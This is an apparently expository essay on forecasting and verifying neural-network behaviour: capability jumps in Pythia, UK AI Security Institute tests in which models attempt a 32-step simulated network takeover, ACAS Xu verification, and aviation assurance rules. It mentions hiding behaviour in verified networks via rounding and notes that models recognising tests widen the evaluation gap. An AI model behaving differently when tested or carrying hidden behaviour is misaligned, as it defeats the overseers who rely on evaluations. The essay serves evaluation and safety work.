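In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of abrupt capability gains in Pythia, a family of small open models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as giving 9 after "1 … 9 1 … 8".

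The probability that a model gave to the correct token stayed very small for a long time and then jumped from one saved copy to the next. After the earliest part of training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps of the 143,000-step run. The jump came at different points for different seeds, but on average it came earlier in larger models. All ten seeds learned the task at the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never did.

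The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Before the jump, the relevant parts of the network, called attention heads, spread their attention roughly evenly over the text. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the place where the sequence had appeared before. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the version of the model from before the jump, that version recovered most of the performance. This is good evidence that the jump reflects a real change in the model, at least for simple tasks in models with less than a four-hundredth as many weights as GPT-3.

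*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures jump at the same point in training in small models. The scoring argument still has supporters, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness of emergence contested.

### A network attack in 32 steps

An evaluator worried about harm may not care whether the jump comes from the model or from the scoring. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

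The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

The calculation for the five digits suggests how a modest improvement could have this effect. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and that one failure ends the attack. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes 0.9³², or about 3%, of its attacks. If its success rate per step rises to a little over 96%, it finishes 30%. An evaluator who tracked only the success rate per step would see a small gain, even though roughly ten times as many attacks would succeed.

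At 90% reliability per step, one more percentage point adds about 1.5 points to the completion rate. The same improvement adds nearly 11 points at 96% and 27.5 at 99%. The curve is continuous, with a Lipschitz constant L of at most 32, but nearly all of its steep part is at high reliability, which models approach as they improve.

The reported step counts are a check on the assumption of equal, independent steps. With a success rate of q per step, the average number of steps completed is q + q² + … + q³². At 90% that comes to 8.7 steps, and at a little over 96% to about 18, both below the reported averages. Working backwards from the averages instead gives:

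| | Average steps | Success per step | Predicted to finish | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 21% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The formula predicts more complete attacks than either model achieved, but ten attempts are too few to reject it. A model with a 21% chance of completing the attack would still fail all ten times in about 9% of such tests. The failed attempts also hint that some steps are harder than others. If Mythos Preview completed 220 steps in total, including 96 in its three full attacks, its seven other attempts stopped after about 18 steps on average, while the formula predicts about 13. These attempts therefore seem to have got stuck late, at a few hard steps, after passing many easy ones.

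If so, a model's average step count is a poor guide to how close it is to finishing. Mythos Preview also failed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that represents an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part. The institute pointed out that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since it never reached any. When a model gets stuck on one hard step, the test can't measure its ability at the later steps.

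#### Results a month later

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The new version finished the simulation The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulation no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. It had the same name as the earlier version, so a test report that identified the model only by name would have been out of date within weeks.

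OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the same post. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2 of 10 from the institute's tests, a difference well within chance. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and 0 in 10 with any rate up to about 26%. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been able to finish occasionally, and the true jump between the two models may have been smaller than the observed jump from 0 to 3.

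The simulated networks were easy targets in other ways. They had no defenders, the models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm, and the attacker started with access to the network. But the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens up to that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might do better, and a person could take over at the few steps that stop a model. In an attack with that kind of human help, the 16 steps that Opus 4.6 completed matter more than its score of zero.

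### Forecasting the jump

The institute also publishes estimates of how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends.

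The February estimate of the doubling time had looked stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But that check used only existing models, so it could not show how the next one would perform. The AI Security Institute says its curve is not a prediction. By May, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks estimated at eight hours or more on every attempt, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

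Another approach is to measure success rates while they are still very small. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists one such method, PassUntil, which lets a model try the same problem many times until it succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts will probably score zero on a test of 100 attempts, but in 100,000 attempts it will succeed about 50 times, enough to track how the rate changes with model size. The method suits problems with short answers, but 10,000 attempts at the 32-step attack, at up to 100 million tokens each, could take a trillion tokens.

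For long tasks, evaluators can measure the success rate on each step separately and multiply the rates. The step counts above are a small test of this method. The prediction was too high both times, because an average treats hard and easy steps alike. Starting the model in the middle of the attack would help, since the evaluator could then measure the late steps even if the model cannot yet reach them unaided.

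Forecasting from the pre-training loss worked well in Du and colleagues' experiments, where all the models learned from the same text. The survey cites a case where it failed because two models that predicted text equally well had dramatically different abilities on material unlike their training data. The loss is an average over all the training text, and a dangerous skill may depend on a small part of it.

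Early elicitation means training a small model directly on the task of interest to see whether it can learn it. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Snell and colleagues in which some models acquired an emergent ability at a smaller size after such training. This suggests the smaller models had the capacity but had seen too few examples. Wei and colleagues report a similar case, in which training models to follow written instructions at first helped only those with about 68 billion weights or more, but other researchers soon got the same behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Early elicitation can therefore give warning of an ability, but a negative result may only mean that nobody has found the right training yet.

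### Small specimens and small models

Engineers also infer the behaviour of large things from small ones. If they double every dimension of a bracket, its weight grows eightfold and the cross-section of its arm fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles. They know these exponents, and that the larger bracket will fail in the same way as the small one unless another kind of failure happens first. Pre-training loss follows a similar scaling law, but no equally reliable rule converts that loss into a success rate on a particular task.

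Aircraft engineers use a ladder of tests, from coupons to whole wings, and predict each result before they run the test. Developers could do the same by training models at, say, a hundredth and a tenth of the final size, writing down the expected scores for the next size, and investigating any surprise before training a larger model. For a capability that depends on the random seed, they would need to train several small models at each size. A small model may still lack the ability that makes the large one dangerous, just as tests on specimens for the jet-engine hub missed a failure that can occur only in a large part.

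Both series of tests end with the full-sized object, so evaluators who test the finished model don't have to extrapolate. But while a wing's strength is fairly definite by the time it reaches the test rig, a finished model can still gain ability. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come after the initial training, from refining a model for specific tasks and from giving it more computing power when it answers. A test result therefore applies to one version with one set of tools and one token budget, and changing any of these may require a new test.

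Evaluators can also leave a margin by restricting a model once it completes a set number of steps, before it can finish the 32-step attack. If they had planned to wait until a model could finish, Opus 4.6's ten failures would have given them no warning. The next model completed six more steps on average, so a limit of 16 steps or fewer would have left room for one such gain, although a model may become able to do a few hard steps all at once.

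## A collision-avoidance network checked by proof

Inferring untested behaviour from a few tests works badly for image classifiers and language models, but for some networks a computer can prove that the network meets a stated requirement for every input in a region. Researchers developed much of this method on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft.

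### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA has been developing. It describes an encounter with seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the angle from the drone's heading to the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
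- the previous advisory.

Every second, the system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

The designers first stored these decisions in a table, with a score for each advisory at each point on a grid of encounters. They thinned the grid until the table was 180 times smaller, but it still had 120 million points and 600 million scores, which take up over 2 GB. To fit on older certified aircraft computers, it would have to be under about 120 MB. When measurements fell between grid points, the system used the scores of the nearest point, so the table itself relied on interpolation.

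In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long to run as the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each network has those two quantities fixed, which leaves five inputs. In the version that most verification researchers use, each network has six layers of 50 units, for a total of 300 units and about 13,000 weights.

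In 10 million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions was 0.01451% with the networks and 0.01472% with the table. The networks did about as well as the table, with a difference of about 21 encounters. But Julian and colleagues pointed out that even millions of simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and suggested using proof to check the states the simulations didn't cover.

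### How a solver covers a whole region

These networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to one linear formula. Each combination of on and off units gives one flat piece of the network's graph.

A tiny invented network with one input x and two units shows how a solver uses this:

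a = max(0, x − 4), b = max(0, 6 − x), y = a + b

Suppose that the output y must never fall below 1 for any x from 0 to 10. Tests at 0, 5 and 10 give outputs of 6, 2 and 6, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a dip in between. A solver instead searches for a violation, an x in the region with y below 1:

1. It calculates bounds. Both x − 4 and 6 − x range from −4 to 6, so a and b each lie between 0 and 6, and y lies between 0 and 12. This doesn't rule out a violation, so the solver splits the problem into cases.
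2. If a is off, x is at most 4. Then 6 − x is at least 2, so b must be on, and y = 6 − x is at least 2.
3. If a and b are both on, x lies between 4 and 6, and y = (x − 4) + (6 − x) = 2.
4. If a is on and b is off, x is at least 6, and y = x − 4 is at least 2.

No case allows y to fall below 1, so the requirement holds for every x from 0 to 10. If a case had allowed it, the solver would have returned an x where y falls below 1, and anyone could check that counterexample by running the network. The solver doesn't need a Lipschitz constant to find a proof or a counterexample, because it examines every linear piece, however steep.

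In a real network, each case is a list of linear constraints on several inputs and hundreds of units. Linear programming, a standard technique, can determine whether any input satisfies them all. The difficulty is that 300 units could produce as many as 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Solvers use bounds to avoid most of these cases. In the example, once a was off, the bounds determined b's state, so a fourth case was unnecessary.

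### The Reluplex results of 2017

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a solver of this kind, *Reluplex*, on the 45 networks. Reluplex lets a unit's input and output disagree temporarily, tries to repair the mismatch, and splits on that unit only after five repairs. In these networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

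They wrote down ten properties. These networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, so each property specifies which scores may be lowest, or how large they may be, for inputs within given ranges.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
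| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
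| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Of 171 combinations of property and network, the solver proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and left 5 unfinished. The finished runs took about ten days in total.

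The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 reflected the networks' tendency to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property had been a poor description of what they wanted.

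Katz and colleagues also measured how far particular inputs could move before the advisory changed. For one input, the limit lay between 0.025 and 0.05 on the networks' scale. They could bound the limit from both sides because an exact solver can find an altered input that changes the answer as well as prove that a distance is safe. The certified radius of an image classifier gives only a distance known to be safe. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports that experts on ACAS Xu dismissed the altered inputs found in one network as small borderline cases.

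### Why these networks were small enough

With only five inputs, a solver can also divide the input region. Halving the range of every input makes 32 smaller regions, each with tighter bounds and fewer undecided units. For a picture with 150,528 inputs, the same step would make 2^150,528 regions, far too many to check.

The requirements were also easy to write down, because distance, angle and speed have direct physical meanings and the table already contained acceptable answers. Nobody can write a list of inequalities on pixel values that describes every picture of a cat, so researchers who verify image classifiers usually prove only that small changes to particular pictures don't change the answer.

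### What solvers could do by 2025

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the results for seven tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. (Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the seventh competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.)

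The ACAS Xu set had grown to 186 problems, because properties 1 to 4 now applied to all 45 networks. Three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds each, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The solved problems included property 6, which had taken Reluplex 50 hours, and property 7, which Reluplex never finished.

The best tools now mostly compute bounds like the 0-to-12 estimate in the example. They use graphics processors to calculate linear upper and lower bounds for the whole network, and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

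Tools can check large networks by proof if the networks have few inputs. One set of problems used networks with up to 68 million weights that generate a picture of a vehicle and then estimate its distance. These networks have only five inputs, the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Three tools solved all 21 problems.

Networks with thousands of inputs remain difficult to verify even when they are smaller. On two CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights and 3,072 inputs, the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 129 of 200 problems with a limit of 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed these problems and left out those that a simpler version of its method could already prove, so the tool's success rate on ordinary pictures would be higher. The largest network in the competition was an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528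 inputs, but fewer than half the teams voted to include it in the main track.

One entrant, SobolBox, uses testing, so its results can be compared directly with those of proof. It spreads sample points evenly over the region, searches for worse points near the most extreme ones, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. On the five-input ACAS Xu problems, it gave 161 correct answers and one wrong answer. On a set of 1,080 problems with 30 inputs, it reported that the property held in 795. α,β-CROWN proved the property in only 433 and reported counterexamples for all the others, so at least 362 of the 795 SobolBox results conflict with a reported counterexample.

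### Including the aircraft's motion

Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. The proof is valid, but an advisory given then comes too late to help much. Avoiding a collision depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves after each one. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety guarantee has to include the aircraft's motion. Engineers call this closed-loop verification, as opposed to open-loop checks of single outputs.

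Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof under favourable assumptions. The drone has perfect sensors and follows every advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They started from near mid-air collisions, which they defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation, and worked backwards:

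1. Divide all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and last advisory.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks there, and keep only the positions where they would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, which proves that the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which means that an encounter starting outside the system's range can end in a collision.

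The number of cases is finite because the system rounds positions, speeds and angles before they reach the networks. Such a proof therefore covers only the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed each collision on the original networks.

They found real collisions within a minute. In one, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles mean directly behind the drone, but they are at opposite ends of the input's range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. The network is continuous in its inputs, but a small change in the aircraft's positions can make the angle input jump from one end of its range to the other.

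When they restricted the drone to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision when the drone used the original networks.

They also ran 150 million random encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude. About 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a near collision, and in all of these the drone flew slower than 453 feet per second. The backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 feet per second, so an engineer with only the random results might have wrongly concluded that faster drones were safe.

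Another approach is to check the network against a theorem about flight. For vertical manoeuvres, earlier researchers had proved which advisories are safe in which situations. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a method that uses this result to check whether a network always chooses a safe advisory, so the solver doesn't have to simulate the aircraft. The method found unsafe advisories, including a case where a network told the aircraft to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then told it to descend at that rate.

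Closed-loop problems now have their own yearly competition category, which Sasaki et al. (2026) describe as complementary to VNN-COMP. Four tools took part in 2026.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Solvers usually reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0. Subtracting first and adding 1 afterwards gives 1. The order of additions varies between processors, which can slightly change a network's scores, as it does for language models on a busy server.

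Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the accumulated error did not guarantee correct results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to use such errors to construct adversarial images for networks that have passed verification.

Using exact arithmetic in the solver doesn't make the proof cover the deployed network, because that network still rounds its calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows how someone could give a network hidden behaviour that appears only on particular hardware or software. In one such setting, the network's predictions change for most inputs, although a check of the theoretical network finds nothing wrong.

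That network was built to deceive, but rounding also caused accidental problems in the 2025 competition. Some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers they counted rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 0 to 19 for another tool, NNV. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of its errors.

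If nobody has tampered with a network, engineers can reasonably guard against rounding errors by requiring the forbidden advisory to lose by more than rounding could change the scores. Bak and Tran avoid the problem by running the network on every rounded input, but their results apply to an aircraft only if its computer does the arithmetic in the same way.

### Properties, sensors and the rest of the envelope

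Within the region it covers, a proof replaces interpolation, so engineers don't have to choose a spacing for tests or argue about which condition is the worst. They have to repeat the proof whenever someone retrains the network, but this takes only two minutes per property.

The region a proof covers can be very small. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' input range, measured by volume. Unless other proofs cover the space between such regions, engineers still have to infer what happens there, as they do between tests. Property 7 covers its network's full input range, but it was one of the hardest to check.

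The network also receives measured positions, which may differ from the true ones. If the radar can be wrong by at most 50 feet, engineers can extend the region by 50 feet and prove the property for the larger region. But the 50-foot limit has to come from testing the radar, and a proof about the network doesn't help if the radar fails to detect the intruder.

The published work describes the neural version as a prototype. In 2017, *DeepSafe* reported that the FAA was exploring it. A year later, Julian and colleagues wrote that using neural networks in certified, safety-critical avionics was unprecedented. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) presents the networks as an alternative to the table-based controller from the standards group RTCA. None of these papers reports that an aircraft in service uses the networks.

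## Aviation rules for machine-learned components

Aircraft companies also want to use networks for tasks such as finding a runway in a camera image, which have no short list of requirements like the one for ACAS Xu. Regulators need other evidence before they approve these networks, but the evidence they normally accept for software is not available.

Engineers who write ordinary software for aircraft systems such as flight control start from requirements, break them into smaller ones, trace the code back to them, and review and test it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this process and reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check such a system against its specification. It attributes the accidents involving these systems to mistakes in the requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not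 dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

A training program sets a neural network's weights from data, so engineers cannot trace a weight to a requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning therefore says that the safety of such systems cannot rest on traditional design assurance.

### Where the rules stood in October 2026

EASA, the European regulator, calls its replacement for code tracing "learning assurance". The applicant gives evidence about the data, the training and the trained network. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, dated March 2024, sets out this approach for systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that share the work with one (Level 2). EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but the agency may refer to it when setting conditions for a particular project.

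EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic. It also covers Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent.

In a separate rulemaking, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in November 2025, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and extend the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's (2026) list of its recent work for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that September included only NPA 2025-07, still as a proposal. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*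 dates the phase that includes the rulemaking to 2024 to 2027.

A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is drafting the industry standard that would tell companies how to comply, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee dates from 2019 and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from 1 August 2025 until mid-September. EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development in its annual report, posted in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave June 2027 as the target for supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning.

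The FAA is further from a rule. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that a learning system may adapt in a way that weakens its original safety. Once such a system's weights change, earlier test reports no longer describe the system in service.

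Unmanned Airspace reported in 2024 that the FAA planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI early and discuss a route to certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

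### A runway camera

One example in EASA's concept paper is a visual landing guidance system studied with the company Daedalean. A system of this kind illustrates the scheme's requirements, though the numbers below are invented.

The applicant first defines the operating envelope, or operational design domain. For the runway camera, it might cover distances from 300 m to 3 km, visibility above 5 km, the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon, and paved runways with painted markings. EASA also suggests that regulators ask what the system should not be used for. Staying inside the envelope avoids extrapolation, but it doesn't show that the network works in untested conditions within the envelope.

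The envelope has perhaps six variables, but each picture the network receives has 150,528 numbers. Two pictures with the same distance, visibility and sun angle can differ in their shadows, tyre marks and parked vehicles. If one of these differences affects the network's output, the envelope is missing a variable, as the test matrix for the jet-engine hub was missing hold time.

#### Data that cover the envelope

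The applicant must then show that the data represent the envelope and leave no gaps. One method that EASA suggests is to divide the envelope into small boxes, count the data in each, and check how the network behaves there. Six variables with five levels each give 15,625 boxes, so 100 pictures per box would require about 1.6 million pictures. Ten variables would require almost a billion.

Pictures from the same approach are also not independent of each other. A three-minute approach filmed at 30 frames a second gives 5,400 pictures of one runway in one kind of weather. Ten thousand approaches give 54 million pictures but at most ten thousand independent trials. Castillo's analysis of the carbon-fibre tape had the same problem, because its 23 specimens came from three lots and counted as little more than three independent specimens.

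Denser data reduce the spacing h in the error bound L · h/2 but do not limit the steepness L, so coverage alone does not justify interpolation.

#### A bound on error for unseen data

The applicant also has to limit how often the network will be wrong on data it has not seen. If a tester takes n new pictures at random from the conditions of use, then with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

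With 10,000 pictures and a measured error rate of 1%, the true rate is at most 2.2%. Halving that 1.2-point margin takes four times as many pictures. The formula doesn't depend on how the network works, so it would hold even for a network whose answers jumped wildly between similar pictures.

This approach does not rely on interpolation between tests. It limits the average error rate over all pictures but not the chance of error on any particular one, so the rate could be 0.1% in most conditions and 50% in one rare kind of light.

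Some theoretical bounds on a network's error require only the training pictures. In the simplest form, the gap between training error and true error is at most about √(p/n) for a network with p weights trained on n pictures. For the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 25 million weights and 1.28 million pictures, this comes to 4.4, which is too large to limit an error rate that cannot exceed 1. More refined bounds exist, and finding usable ones was part of MLEAP, a two-year research project on meeting the learning-assurance objectives. EASA has published the project's final report.

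#### Stability under small changes

EASA requires a network to be stable, meaning that a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. Of the agency's requirements, only this one can restore interpolation between tests, because it limits L.

How much it restores depends on which inputs the applicant varies. Suppose the network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline, and its error changes by at most 0.02 m for each metre of change in the distance to the runway. With tests every 100 m, no point is more than 50 m from a test, so the error there differs from the nearest result by at most 0.02 × 50 = 1 m. An engineer with a margin of 3 m can accept that, just as for a bracket. But the figure of 0.02 most likely comes from many simulator runs, and it holds only while the weather, the light and everything else stay as they were in those runs.

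Stability over pixel values helps less. Two photographs of one runway taken a second apart may differ by 5% of the brightness range in a typical pixel value, which puts them about 19 units apart. The certified radius of 1.16 calculated earlier for an image classifier is about a sixteenth of that distance, so the proved regions around neighbouring pictures do not meet. A solver can verify the inputs between tests only for networks with a handful of inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu.

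#### Monitoring in service

After approval, the operator watches for signs that the system is getting worse or that conditions no longer match the data. Airlines similarly inspect fan hubs for cracks, but a crack takes hundreds of flights to grow, while a network's wrong answer comes without warning. Monitoring can show that errors are becoming more common, but it usually can't predict the next one.

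Engineers can catch individual errors with a guard, a simple program that checks each output before the aircraft acts on it. The guard for the runway camera might compare the network's position estimate with one from satellite navigation and hand control to the pilot if the two differ by more than 50 m. Engineers can qualify the guard in the ordinary way. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this design where checking an answer is easier than producing it.

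Suppose the network gives a dangerous position in 1 approach in 1,000 and the guard misses 1 dangerous position in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous position gets through once in 10 million approaches. If even 1 in 100 of the network's failures has a cause that also defeats the guard, one gets through about once in 100,000 approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against simply assuming independence, so a guard that relies on the same camera as the network would be a poor choice. Used well, a guard makes it less important to predict the network's behaviour between tests.

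### Three divided by n

One could ignore all of this and fly the system until the record speaks for itself. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, it survives n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record, so with 95% confidence:

p ≤ about 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. By this rule, the crack inspectors who found 29 cracks out of 29 have a miss rate of at most about 10% (3/29). Likewise, a hundred correct pictures in one of the runway camera's boxes show only that the error rate in that box is below 3%.

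The most critical aircraft functions have a target of no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the equivalent requirement that no such failure is expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous testing. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to fly that many hours. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and changing the software would restart the count.

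Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if we know nothing else about it.

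Aircraft makers justify claimed failure rates of 10⁻⁹ per hour by arguing from the design. Three sensors that each fail once in 1,000 hours would all fail in the same hour once in a billion hours, if engineers can show that nothing disables all three together. Such arguments require engineers to understand how the parts work, and they don't have that understanding of trained networks.

Counting failure-free hours is practical for less critical functions. If the target is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, 300,000 hours without a failure are enough, and 100 aircraft can fly that many in a year. EASA scales the effort to the risk, so the runway camera could qualify this way if the pilot can see the runway and the guard works.

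The result holds only for the conditions sampled, however large n is. Suppose the runway camera completes 30,000 approaches without an error, all between April and October, so that its error rate in those conditions is below 1 in 10,000. In service, 1% of approaches end on a snow-covered runway, and the camera could fail on all of them. In general, if a share s of the conditions of use is missing from the test, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n + s. Here it is 1.01%, about a hundred times the limit calculated from the test alone, and a million more approaches in those months would not bring it below 1%.

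### Models without a fixed envelope

EASA first requires a defined operating envelope, and the statistical argument depends on knowing what share of use the test represents. Developers of general-purpose language models can provide neither, because people use the same model to write poems, summarise contracts and attack networks, and the developer cannot list the conditions of use before release.

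According to Bloomfield and Rushby, safety engineers start with the environment in which a system will work, then define what the system must do there and which situations could cause harm. A developer of a general-purpose model can do little of this because the environment is unknown. The FAA avoids the problem by certifying only aircraft, engines and propellers, and judging software only as part of a particular aircraft.

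The scheme could probably extend to a language model with a narrow use. EASA's use cases also include a system that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot. Suppose a company built one from a language model that listens to the controller. The input is aviation radio speech, and the output is one of a few hundred valid frequencies. A guard can check that the frequency exists and belongs to a nearby station, and the pilot can ask the controller to repeat it. The applicant can define an envelope, collect recordings from it, and count errors. The approval would cover only this use of the model, and the evidence would provide very little support for using the same model to write maintenance instructions.

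The weights must also stay the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The radio assistant would therefore need a frozen copy of its model.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models that recognise tests are one cause. In the snow example's terms, s is large and unknown. If a fifth of what people do with a model resembles nothing in its tests, passing every test cannot bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 20%.

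### Crash tests and chatbots

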